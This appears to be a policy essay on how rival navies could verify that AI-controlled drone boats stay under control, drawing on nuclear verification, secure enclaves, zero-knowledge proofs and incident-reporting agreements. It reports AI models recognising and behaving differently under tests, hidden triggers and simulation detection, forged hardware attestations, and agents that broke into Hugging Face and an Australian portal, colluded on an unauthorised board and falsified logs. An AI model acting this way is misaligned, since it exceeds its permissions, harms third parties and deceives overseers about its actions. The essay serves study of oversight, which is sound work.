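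Examining the model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. But A needs to know whether a model noticed a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably detect recognition from internal activity before the symbol appeared.

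It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved more safely after mentioning a test, but also one in which adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on their answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

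The jump from 40 to 80 percent in the example is therefore an assumption, and a fairly pessimistic one. An uncontrolled system that passes every test it recognises and 40 percent of the others would have to recognise two thirds of the tests to pass 80 percent overall. If it recognised 45.5 percent, as the newer Claude model did when asked, A would put the chance that the system is under control at 59 percent after a pass.

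All this evidence comes from language models, and the AI on a drone boat may be better or worse at detecting tests. It could learn to behave differently in a simulator without understanding what a test is. B could also build in the difference deliberately, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests.

More realistic tests may help. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained marked almost all of one set of exam questions as tests, but almost none of the tasks in two sets that required it to act as an agent. It may have failed to mark some cases, since the original model had mentioned being tested in some of the agent tasks. A realistic test of B's boats would take place at sea, with heavy jamming and an opponent who tries to trick them. This would give A much better evidence that the boats obey orders in war, but A would also see how they fight.

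## Proving control without revealing strength

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The surest way to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead is to measure what is inside, but a good measurement would also show how the warhead works. Since the 1990s, scientists have looked for ways to verify warheads without revealing their design, and some of their ideas also apply to military AI.

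### Information barriers

American and Russian agreements have limited deployed warheads, which inspectors can count by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. An agreement that also limited warheads in storage would require inspectors to check the warheads themselves.

One approach is an information barrier, a closed device that measures a warhead, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or red light. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain that the host, which owns the warhead, must be sure that the device does not leak the measurement, while the inspector must be sure that a green light comes from a genuine measurement. Satisfying both is hard because the device will probably stay with the host before the inspection, and the host could tamper with it.

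The device also needs a rule for what counts as a warhead. It can check agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, a warhead the inspectors already accept as genuine. Checking attributes requires less secret information, but a host that knows the threshold also knows which fakes will pass.

Both approaches also apply to boats. For example, turning back within 30 seconds of a recall is an attribute, while carrying the same software as the boat that passed the test is a template match.

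### The zero-knowledge protocol

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure from cryptography that convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their illustration, Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts them and finds that they match, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot tell what that number was.

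The three scientists published a version for warheads in *Nature*, as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would go:

1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, for example from a missile in active service.
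2. The host claims that the other warheads are identical to it.
3. Working alone, the host loads several sets of neutron detectors with the "negative" of the warhead's neutron image.
4. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead.
5. A neutron beam passes through each warhead, and the detectors add its image to the negative.
6. Both sides read the totals.

If a warhead matches the reference, each detector shows the count it would have shown with nothing in the beam. If that count is 1,000 and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to add 600, the host preloads the detector with 400, and the inspector sees 1,000. A fake that lets through enough to add 700 would produce 1,100. Random noise doesn't reveal the design either, because a total of 1,000 varies by about 32 however it is split between the preload and the measurement. The detectors are tubes of gel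 in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so they have no electronics that either side could tamper with.

A host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors with the negative of a fake warhead, but this works only if the inspector puts that set behind the fake. With one reference warhead and one fake, that happens half the time. The host would escape detection in five straight rounds about 3 percent of the time, and Glaser (2015) accordingly puts the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds. A failed attempt also reveals some of the host's secret information, because the mismatch appears as a pattern in the detectors.

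Philippe and colleagues tested the method on two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a hood. When the cubes matched the reference arrangement, the counts differed from the expected total only by ordinary chance variation. Three of four altered arrangements produced unmistakable differences. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3 percent of the time, so an inspector would want to repeat the test. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the method needs much more work before anyone could rely on it for real warheads.

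The protocol suits warheads because the inspector only needs to know that two objects are the same, whereas a rival inspecting a military AI also needs to know what it does.

### Committing to a model

A state can easily show that two pieces of software are the same by making a cryptographic commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. If A adds a long random number to the file containing its boats' model and publishes the hash of the result, B learns nothing useful about the model. But A can't later pass off a different model as the same one, because changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash.

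Hashing is a mature technique that takes little computation, but rivals may distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a warhead-tracking prototype that combines hash functions so that neither side has to rely on the other's.

A commitment does not show which software a computer is running. States could show this with attestation, a statement signed by the computer's hardware. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. As the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software, and the chip signs the results. The chip also signs a fresh random number from the verifier, so the computer's owner cannot replay an old statement. To know what the hashes mean, the verifier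 must build the same software from public source code and get identical files.

Cloud companies already sell computers that support attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that a particular safety program ran when an AI agent produced a response. The program has to be public, but the agent's other data can stay secret.

### Testing a secret model with secret tests

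A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. One side can load its model into the enclave and the other can load its tests. Before sending anything, both sides use attestation to check the software that will run the tests.

Trask and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private safety tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The enclave, which ran on an Nvidia H100 chip, was meant to hide the tests from Google and the model from the testers. The researchers believe this was the first such trial to use one organisation's proprietary model and another's private tests. A 2024 trial had used GPT-2, a much older model, and five rows of test data.

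Running a model in an enclave can add little overhead. Trask and colleagues cite less than 5 percent for the kind they used. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a slower enclave without a graphics chip. Their model produced 1.8 tokens a second in it, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on a graphics chip. Most of the slowdown came from the processor, since the model ran at only 2.0 tokens a second on it outside the enclave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that H100 enclaves worked on only one chip at a time. One chip may be enough for a boat's model, but not for the largest mission planners.

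State A would run the model itself and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the model it had committed to gave a certain answer to a certain input. State B could check the proof without seeing the model or relying on trusted hardware.

These proofs are slow to produce. Creating one typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original computation, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 13 billion parameters, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. The model on a drone boat might be a thousand times smaller. If the time fell in proportion, each step would take about 0.8 seconds, which would be acceptable for a test in port but might be too slow in a chase.

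Anchuri and colleagues propose a faster check. A would commit to every intermediate value in the computation and then reveal the values along a few randomly chosen paths through the network. This takes milliseconds and can catch A using a very different model, but each check reveals a little about the real model. The paper discusses ways to add secrecy, which would be necessary for a weapon.

| Tool | What B can confirm | What stays secret | What B has to trust |
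|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A has not changed the model since publishing the hash | The model | The hash function |
| Attestation | Which software a computer is running | Data that the software keeps private | The chip's maker and whoever has the computer |
| Secure enclave | How A's model did on B's tests | The model and the tests | The chip's maker and whoever has the computer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A's model gave this answer to this input | The model, but not the tests | The mathematics |
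| Random-path check | A did not use a very different model | Most of the model, but not the tests | The mathematics and some statistical assumptions |

With a zero-knowledge proof, A runs the model itself, so it has to see B's tests. A could then train its boats to pass them next time, so B would need new tests for each inspection. Of the tools in the table, only an enclave is designed to test behaviour while keeping both sides' secrets.

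*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says secure testing is "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for states to use against each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) find six possible ways to verify an agreement, from security features in chips to interviews and whistleblowers, but expect states to be able to get around the hardware methods until research advances. They focus on computing that occupies thousands of chips for months, but note that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military uses. B would therefore have to inspect A's boats as well as its data centres.

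### An inspection in port

Suppose A has 100 drone boats and wants to convince B that they obey recalls and stay inside their zones. The two navies could use the following procedure:

1. A publishes a hash of the software that directs its boats. It leaves out the zone coordinates, which change with each mission.
2. Each side writes 150 simulated encounters, encrypts them and publishes their hash, so that it cannot change them later.
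3. B draws a number between 1 and 100. A's crew takes the storage drive out of that boat while B's officers watch.
4. Technicians from both navies connect the drive to a test computer that they have checked together. The computer compares the software with A's hash and stops if they differ.
5. Each side sends the computer the key to its encounters. In some, a recall arrives in the middle of a chase. In others, an intruder flees across the boundary or the boat's order expires.
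6. The computer runs all 300 encounters and prints "pass" or "fail" for recalls and again for zones. It signs the result together with the hashes of the model and the tests.
7. The technicians erase the computer's memory.

The signature stops either side from attaching the result to a different model or test. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) similarly links its attestations, so tampering with the model or any input invalidates everything that follows.

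Drawing the boat at random from the fleet serves the same purpose as taking a reference warhead from an active missile. A could build an especially obedient model for the inspection, but it would have to deploy its boats with that model too.

B learns nothing about how quickly the boat finds an intruder or how it plans an interception, and A does not learn which situations worry B. A's encounters are useful because they can cover faults B does not know about, such as the failure of a particular sensor. However, B cannot tell whether A's encounters are difficult, so it should rely mainly on its own. If the model makes no mistakes in B's 150 encounters, B can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 2 percent of similar ones.

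### Cheating, leaks and untested situations

A could load different software after the inspectors leave. Anchuri and colleagues describe a civilian version, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers but substitutes an unbiased one during an audit. Repeated inspections are a known remedy. If 10 of A's 100 boats carry other software, inspecting one boat at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. Inspecting one at random every month has a 72 percent chance over a year.

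This works only if A cannot reload a boat's software between the draw and the inspection, and reloading could take only minutes. B could draw only from boats already in port under joint guard, or put tamper-evident seals on the boats' data ports. A would also have to publish a new hash and repeat the tests after every update. The inspections would end in a war, because A would stop letting inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on the consent of the states it inspects and cannot enforce compliance on its own.

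The test computer is a harder problem. Trask and colleagues say that users of an enclave must trust the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not to collude against them. In their trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the testers depended on the chip to keep Google out. A rival navy would be much less willing to accept this arrangement, especially if the chip came from the other side's country.

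Physical access to the computer is also a concern. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations for recent Intel server chips, and could also pass Nvidia's check while running a program with no protection. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against this kind of attack. A partial remedy is to keep the computer in a room that both sides guard, so that neither is alone with it.

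Guards cannot find a flaw that the manufacturer built into the chip. In the warhead protocol, the inspector takes spare detectors home to check them. B could likewise buy ten computers jointly with A, choose one at random for the test and take others apart. The American Physical Society article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports an argument for developing inspection equipment together, so that each side knows what it should look like on arrival. But a chip is much harder to check than a gel-filled detector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single way of checking chips good enough against a highly capable adversary.

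The two navies could run the same tests in enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues observe that this makes the result more trustworthy but weakens secrecy, because one broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the tests. A would therefore have to accept more risk to its secrets to give B better evidence.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid trusted processors altogether. They have designed, but not yet built, a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. An optical splitter on the line that carries the hashes to the inspectors gives the data centre's owner a copy of the signal, so the owner can check that nothing else gets out. The inspectors can later demand the data behind randomly chosen hashes and have a separate facility check it without showing it to them. If the owner misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks have a 96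 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The design could help with cyber agents and planning models that run in data centres. In port, a similar splitter would let A see everything that left the test computer, although B would still have to trust that the computer ran the tests properly. No one has yet solved that problem to a standard rival militaries could reasonably accept.

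The tests can also reveal more than their designers intend, because B chooses the conditions and learns from each pass or fail. If B wants to know how much jamming makes A's boats miss a recall, it can set every encounter in an inspection to the same jamming level, then raise or lower the level in the next inspection depending on whether the boat passes. Ten inspections would narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the original range. B could use what it learned to disable recalls, or to predict when A's boats would be hard to control.

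Known remedies for this include limiting the number of inspections and agreeing on a mix of encounters in advance, with the computer choosing the level of jamming at random. The navies should also leave out any score for finding or intercepting a target. A failed test would still reveal something about A's weaknesses, just as a fake warhead leaves a pattern in the detectors.

B might also work out how long A's model takes to make decisions if the computer printed its result as soon as it finished, so the computer can wait until an agreed time to print it. Cankaya and colleagues' device similarly retimes outgoing data so that nobody can hide a message in the delays. A shielded room and a separate power supply would make it harder to learn anything from radio signals or electricity use.

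A different risk comes from the code that connects A's model to the simulator. A may want to keep this code secret because it shows how the boat's sensors work. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. This protects B's tests from theft, but the hidden code could still detect a simulation and make the boat act safely during the test. That would be a deliberate version of the problem of models that detect when they are being tested.

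Nobody knows how to close the gap between the test and a battle. A damaged boat, for example, may receive sensor data unlike anything in the simulator. A could also build in a wartime mode triggered by a secret code, which no realistic number of tests would find by chance. A might have a good reason for this mode, such as blocking forged recalls from B, and the boats would still obey their own commanders. But B could not assume that the boats would behave in a war as they did in port. At best, the inspection would show that A's boats probably obey recalls and zone limits in peacetime conditions like those the two navies tested.

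### Records of human authorisation

An easier option is for A to prove that a person approved each strike, which requires no simulator and lets A keep its model secret. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes something similar for a fictional military search-and-rescue drone. A chip checks each manoeuvre against the mission's limits, and the drone returns signed records when it reconnects. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

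A could adapt the idea by giving officers cards that sign approvals. The boat's weapon circuit would fire only after receiving an approval that named the target, the area and an expiry time. A chip would sign a record of the approval and the shot, and each record would include the hash of the previous one. Every evening A would publish a single hash for the whole log. A could not later change or delete a record without B noticing, but it could show B one record and keep the rest secret.

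The method relies on ordinary digital signatures, which computers can produce in a fraction of a second. It works with any AI, and an update does not require new tests.

B could also check old records without seeing the whole log. Suppose one in ten of A's shots last year lacked an approval. If B chose 30 records at random, it would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of those shots. A would have to reveal how many records there were, and therefore roughly how often its boats fired, but it could reduce the harm by waiting until the missions were long over.

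The main weakness of authorisation logs is that an officer may approve a target without examining it, and signing the logs doesn't fix this. A valid record doesn't show that a person held the card, since A could give the signing key to a program. It also provides little evidence of whether the weapon obeyed orders after the approval. The boat that strayed across the boundary never fired, so its log would look normal, and only a test of its behaviour could reveal the fault.

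The records are least convincing when A most needs B to believe them. If one of A's boats sinks a patrol vessel by mistake, A has to prove that nobody approved the attack. It can show B a log with no approval in it, but B may suspect that the order came by another route. A chip on the boat that recorded every shot could show that the weapon fired without approval, but A had physical access to the chip before and after the attack and could have tampered with it.

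## Exchanging reports of incidents and near misses

A warning that reaches B while one of A's boats is still on its way is harder to dismiss than a log A produces after the boat has sunk a patrol vessel, because a navy planning an attack has good reason not to announce it.

### What a report does

Suppose A loses control of an armed boat heading for B's coast. If A tells B, B can move its ships out of the way or sink the boat. B also has a reason to see whatever happens next as a malfunction. If A later explains what went wrong, B can look for the same flaw in its own boats.

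B should give more weight to a malfunction report that arrives before the boat fires than to one that arrives after. Suppose B thinks a boat crossing its boundary is as likely to be an attack as a malfunction. Suppose also that A would send an early warning in 80 percent of malfunctions but only 10 percent of attacks, because a warning gives up the advantage of surprise. If a warning arrives, B should put the chance of a malfunction at 89 percent. An explanation after the boat has fired is much weaker evidence, since A would offer one either way. If A claimed a malfunction after 95 percent of malfunctions and 90 percent of attacks, the claim would raise B's estimate only from 50 to 51 percent.

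An agreement to warn each other can also make an unnoticed fault look more like an attack, unless B allows for the chance that A did not know about it. On the same figures, B should put the chance of a malfunction at only 18 percent if no warning comes. But A cannot report a fault it has not noticed, and its boats can be out of radio contact for hours.

### Why states hide failures

A navy that reports a failure shows its rival where a weapon is weak. The report may also embarrass the government, and the officer who writes it may lose a promotion. The navy has to weigh these drawbacks against the chance that its rival will find out anyway.

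Suppose A loses 3 units by reporting a failure and 10 units if B catches it hiding one. A should then report only if B has more than a 30 percent chance of discovering the failure. That chance is well above 30 percent for a burning tanker, but below it for a boat that leaves its zone at night for ten minutes and returns, because only A's own staff are likely to know.

A will therefore tend to report what B already knows and hide the near misses, even though both sides could learn more from the near misses. A boat that turns back brings home its sensors and log, which A would not get back if B had sunk the boat.

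### The nuclear accidents agreement of 1971

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, American and Soviet negotiators set up a separate working group on how to avoid misunderstandings after a nuclear incident. This led to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State), which took effect on 30 September 1971.

Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side also had to notify the other if warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and could ask about an unexplained incident. Urgent messages went over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. However, each government judged for itself whether an incident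 was dangerous enough to report.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. Moscow arguably should have told Washington, but the outside world did not learn of the episode until the 1990s. By contrast, when a Soviet missile submarine caught fire near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan within about a day. The submarine had surfaced in waters that the US Navy watched closely, so the Soviet Union could hardly have hidden it. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the expectation that states report incidents their rivals can see.

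### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other and made threatening manoeuvres. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 prohibited simulated attacks and required each navy's surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side would normally give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, report incidents through its naval attaché in the other's capital, and meet the other once a year to review how the agreement was working.

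The annual review went ahead in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan a few months earlier. The United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had violated the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the US Navy considered postponing the review. A Pentagon legal adviser replied that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow, where its hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The delegation declined the more lavish entertainment.

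Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He ran one of the two navies, so he was not a neutral judge, but better political relations cannot explain the improvement, because relations were very poor in the early 1980s. The reviews continued after the Cold War. EUCOM's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* records one in Moscow in June 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea.

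The agreement is an encouraging precedent for two navies with drones, but it has two limitations. Crews on both sides usually saw the incidents, so neither navy had to admit to something the other had missed. The agreement also covered only the high seas. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve allies with such agreements, all for incidents outside territorial waters. None of these agreements would cover a boat that strays into B's waters in a narrow strait.

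The United States and China signed a weaker maritime agreement in January 1998, which set up consultations. Communication between them in crises has been poor. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after two aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also cancelled several military dialogues when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The Americans kept their 1980 meeting because they had a complaint to make, whereas Beijing has used silence to show displeasure.

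### The convention that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. By September, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A state must report an accident if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and could affect safety in another country. It must immediately give the nature, time and exact place of the accident, either directly or through the IAEA. It can send information on the cause, the likely course of events and radiation measurements later. This order suits emergencies because the state can send the first message before anyone understands what happened. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear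 powers said they would report them.

The convention cannot make a state admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which many scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its facilities were responsible, and no country reported an accident. Neighbouring countries at least knew from the cloud that something had happened. They would have no such evidence if a drone crossed a boundary unseen and returned.

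### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The American aviation regulator opened a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names from the reports before analysing or publishing them. The regulator normally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that international aviation rules also require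 investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

Two hostile navies could not copy much of NASA's system for collecting safety reports from pilots. NASA can hide which pilot made a mistake, but if only navies A and B exchange reports, B knows that any report it didn't write came from A. The aviation regulator can promise not to punish a pilot, but nobody has the authority over both navies to make a similar promise. NASA can also compare reports from many airlines without giving one airline's secrets to another, but rivals lack a third party that both would trust with the faults of their weapons.

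The other precedents depend less on outsiders. The parties to the 1971 and 1972 agreements message each other directly, and the IAEA mostly relays information that states could send themselves. A could also run an aviation-style scheme within its own navy. Crews would report near misses to an office that does not decide their promotions, and A would choose which lessons to share with B. B might learn only some of them, but A would at least know what had happened.

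### What should trigger a report

The US-China channel, which the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026, has no public rules yet. In mid-October, officials hoped to settle a basic framework before the Shenzhen summit and work out the operating details later, according to 최's Korean news report *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*. In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of the two governments alerting each other to "serious incidents", which leaves open what counts as serious.

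Three specialists suggested triggers to VOA. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems or anything similarly critical should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

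Triolo's trigger is the most useful for near misses because it doesn't require harm. Chan's trigger would keep the number of reports manageable, but would miss an agent that entered a hospital's network and left without damaging it. Deliberate attacks, which Sisson would include, are a more difficult case. Karson and Koh would include misuse by criminals and other non-state actors but handle clearly hostile acts by a state through a different channel, since a state is unlikely to report its own attack through a safety channel.

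Existing AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues point out that one threshold in California's SB 53 requires over 50 people to be killed or badly hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. A drone boat could sink a patrol vessel with 20 sailors aboard without reaching either figure. Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight criteria on ten cases. The criteria covered a software flaw that had done little damage but could have done much more. However, they excluded a case of military AI targeting without assessing its severity, because their framework follows existing legal exclusions. Two navies that copied civilian rules could exclude their own weapons by accident.

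In the strait, A and B could report any armed boat that leaves its authorised area towards the other side, fires without authorisation or ignores a recall. Loss of contact needs a narrower rule, because if each of A's 100 boats lost contact once a week, B would receive about 14 alerts a day and might stop reading them. The rule could cover only armed boats that could reach B's waters before A expects to hear from them again. The navies could also count several minor incidents together if they have the same cause, a rule from European financial regulation that Gomez and colleagues recommend.

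### The deadline and the sender

A boat travelling at 30 knots crosses 12 nautical miles of territorial sea in 24 minutes, but arranging a call on the telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. A workable schedule for drones would be a first alert within minutes, a fuller account within perhaps three days, and a regular meeting to discuss lessons. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between formal incident reports and the continuing exchange of safety knowledge. Near misses that pose no immediate danger belong in the slower exchange, where A can omit dates and combine several cases to reveal less about any one boat.

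Deciding who should send the alert is harder. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the US-China channel, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. They suggest the State Department and China's foreign ministry, each backed by a technical agency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI that operates in the physical world. For a drone boat, the military route seems better, since a naval duty officer will know about the boat long before a diplomat does. The September summit may help, because the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*.

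The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1987, offer a compromise. A State Department official directs the American centre, and the deputy is traditionally a senior military officer. The centres also handle routine notices of missile launches, which gives their staff regular practice outside crises. An AI centre would need an institution clearly in charge of it, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of reducing AI risks with China, and that China has a similar problem.

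A government can receive an alert on time and still fail to pass it to the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile. The navies should therefore run drills that send test alerts all the way to the ships' captains, and each navy should confirm that an alert has arrived.

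### What to include, and how to deter false reports

The first alert needs to say little more than what happened, when and where, as the 1986 convention requires. For a weapon, A should also say whether it is armed, whether A still controls it, what B should do to stay safe, and when the next message will come. A can leave out how the boat finds targets, how many other boats run the same software, where its patrol zone is and what caused the fault. Karson and Koh would also keep attribution and intelligence out of the channel. But A has to say whether it ordered the boat's action, because B needs to know that most.

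B might abuse the channel by sending a boat to probe A's defences and calling it a malfunction. A can look for signs of this by counting the malfunctions B reports. If B's record suggests one real malfunction every two years, the chance of five independent ones in a single year is about 0.02 percent. The calculation fails if one bad update affects the whole fleet, so A should ask whether the incidents share a cause.

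A stronger safeguard could build on the 1971 duty to make a stray weapon harmless. A state that reports an armed boat out of control could agree that the other side may sink it. This would discourage false reports meant to cover an attack, because the attacker would give up the boat it needed, while an honest navy would lose only a boat it might have lost anyway. The report could also include a cryptographic hash of the control station's log, so that any later changes to the log could be detected. To protect honest senders, both sides could promise not to treat a report as an admission of liability and not to publish it for an agreed period. A promise between rivals is weak protection, so the first message should contain nothing that A could not accept becoming public.

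### Hugging Face and the Australian health portal

Two civilian incidents in 2026 show where such a scheme could fail. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. On 26 August, METR, which tests AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. According to VOA, the agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

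Triolo's trigger would have covered the intrusion from the start if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. But if a 24-hour deadline had begun when OpenAI recognised its agents, the report could have arrived as late as 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. The victim would have known about the attack for at least four days without knowing who was behind it.

A right to ask would help more than a shorter deadline. As in the 1971 agreement, the victim's government could send a description of the intrusion and ask whether any American system might be responsible. That request would have given OpenAI a reason to search its records on 16 July. But the agents falsified logs, and a government that relied on such records could honestly but wrongly deny responsibility. Governments should therefore state in each answer how confident they are and whether their evidence comes from logs that the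 AI could not change.

The other intrusion crossed a border. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, a government site for health data. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the breach. Australia reportedly received notice weeks after the breach was discovered.

A reporting deadline could have made a difference in this case, because somebody already knew about the intrusion. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but Beijing might well have taken weeks of silence for concealment. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

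A government cannot share information about an incident that a company has not reported to it, so Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. Those rules would need short deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, so a company could obey the law and still leave a foreign government uninformed for two weeks.

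A navy has an advantage over these companies because it belongs to the government that has to send the alert and has officers on duty all night. But a navy may keep even an attack on its own ships secret, whereas Hugging Face could announce that someone had attacked it. Naval officers also need legal permission to describe a weapon's failure to a rival.

### A report from A to B

Suppose one of A's boats leaves its patrol zone during a chase and enters B's waters. Nine minutes later, A's duty officer sends this message:

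> At 02:11 UTC one of our uncrewed boats entered your waters at the position attached. It is heading north-east at about 20 knots and carries weapons. Nobody in our chain of command ordered it to enter your waters or attack anything. It has not responded to two recall orders, and we are still trying to regain control. Please keep all vessels at least five nautical miles away. If it threatens them, you may sink it, and we will not treat doing so as an attack on us. We attach a hash of our control station's log up to 02:15. We will write again by 02:40.

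A tells B where the danger is, denies ordering the boat's actions, and says what B may do in response. A withholds the log, the boat's orders, the boundaries of its zone and how it was tracking the other vessel. A also doesn't say whether its other boats have the same fault.

The boat turns back at 02:31 without firing, and A reports this at once. Two days later, A adds a short explanation:

> The boat had a valid order to drive a vessel away from our waters. The order expired during the chase, but the boat continued. We have found no sign of outside interference. We suggest testing whether your own boats stop when an order expires during a chase.

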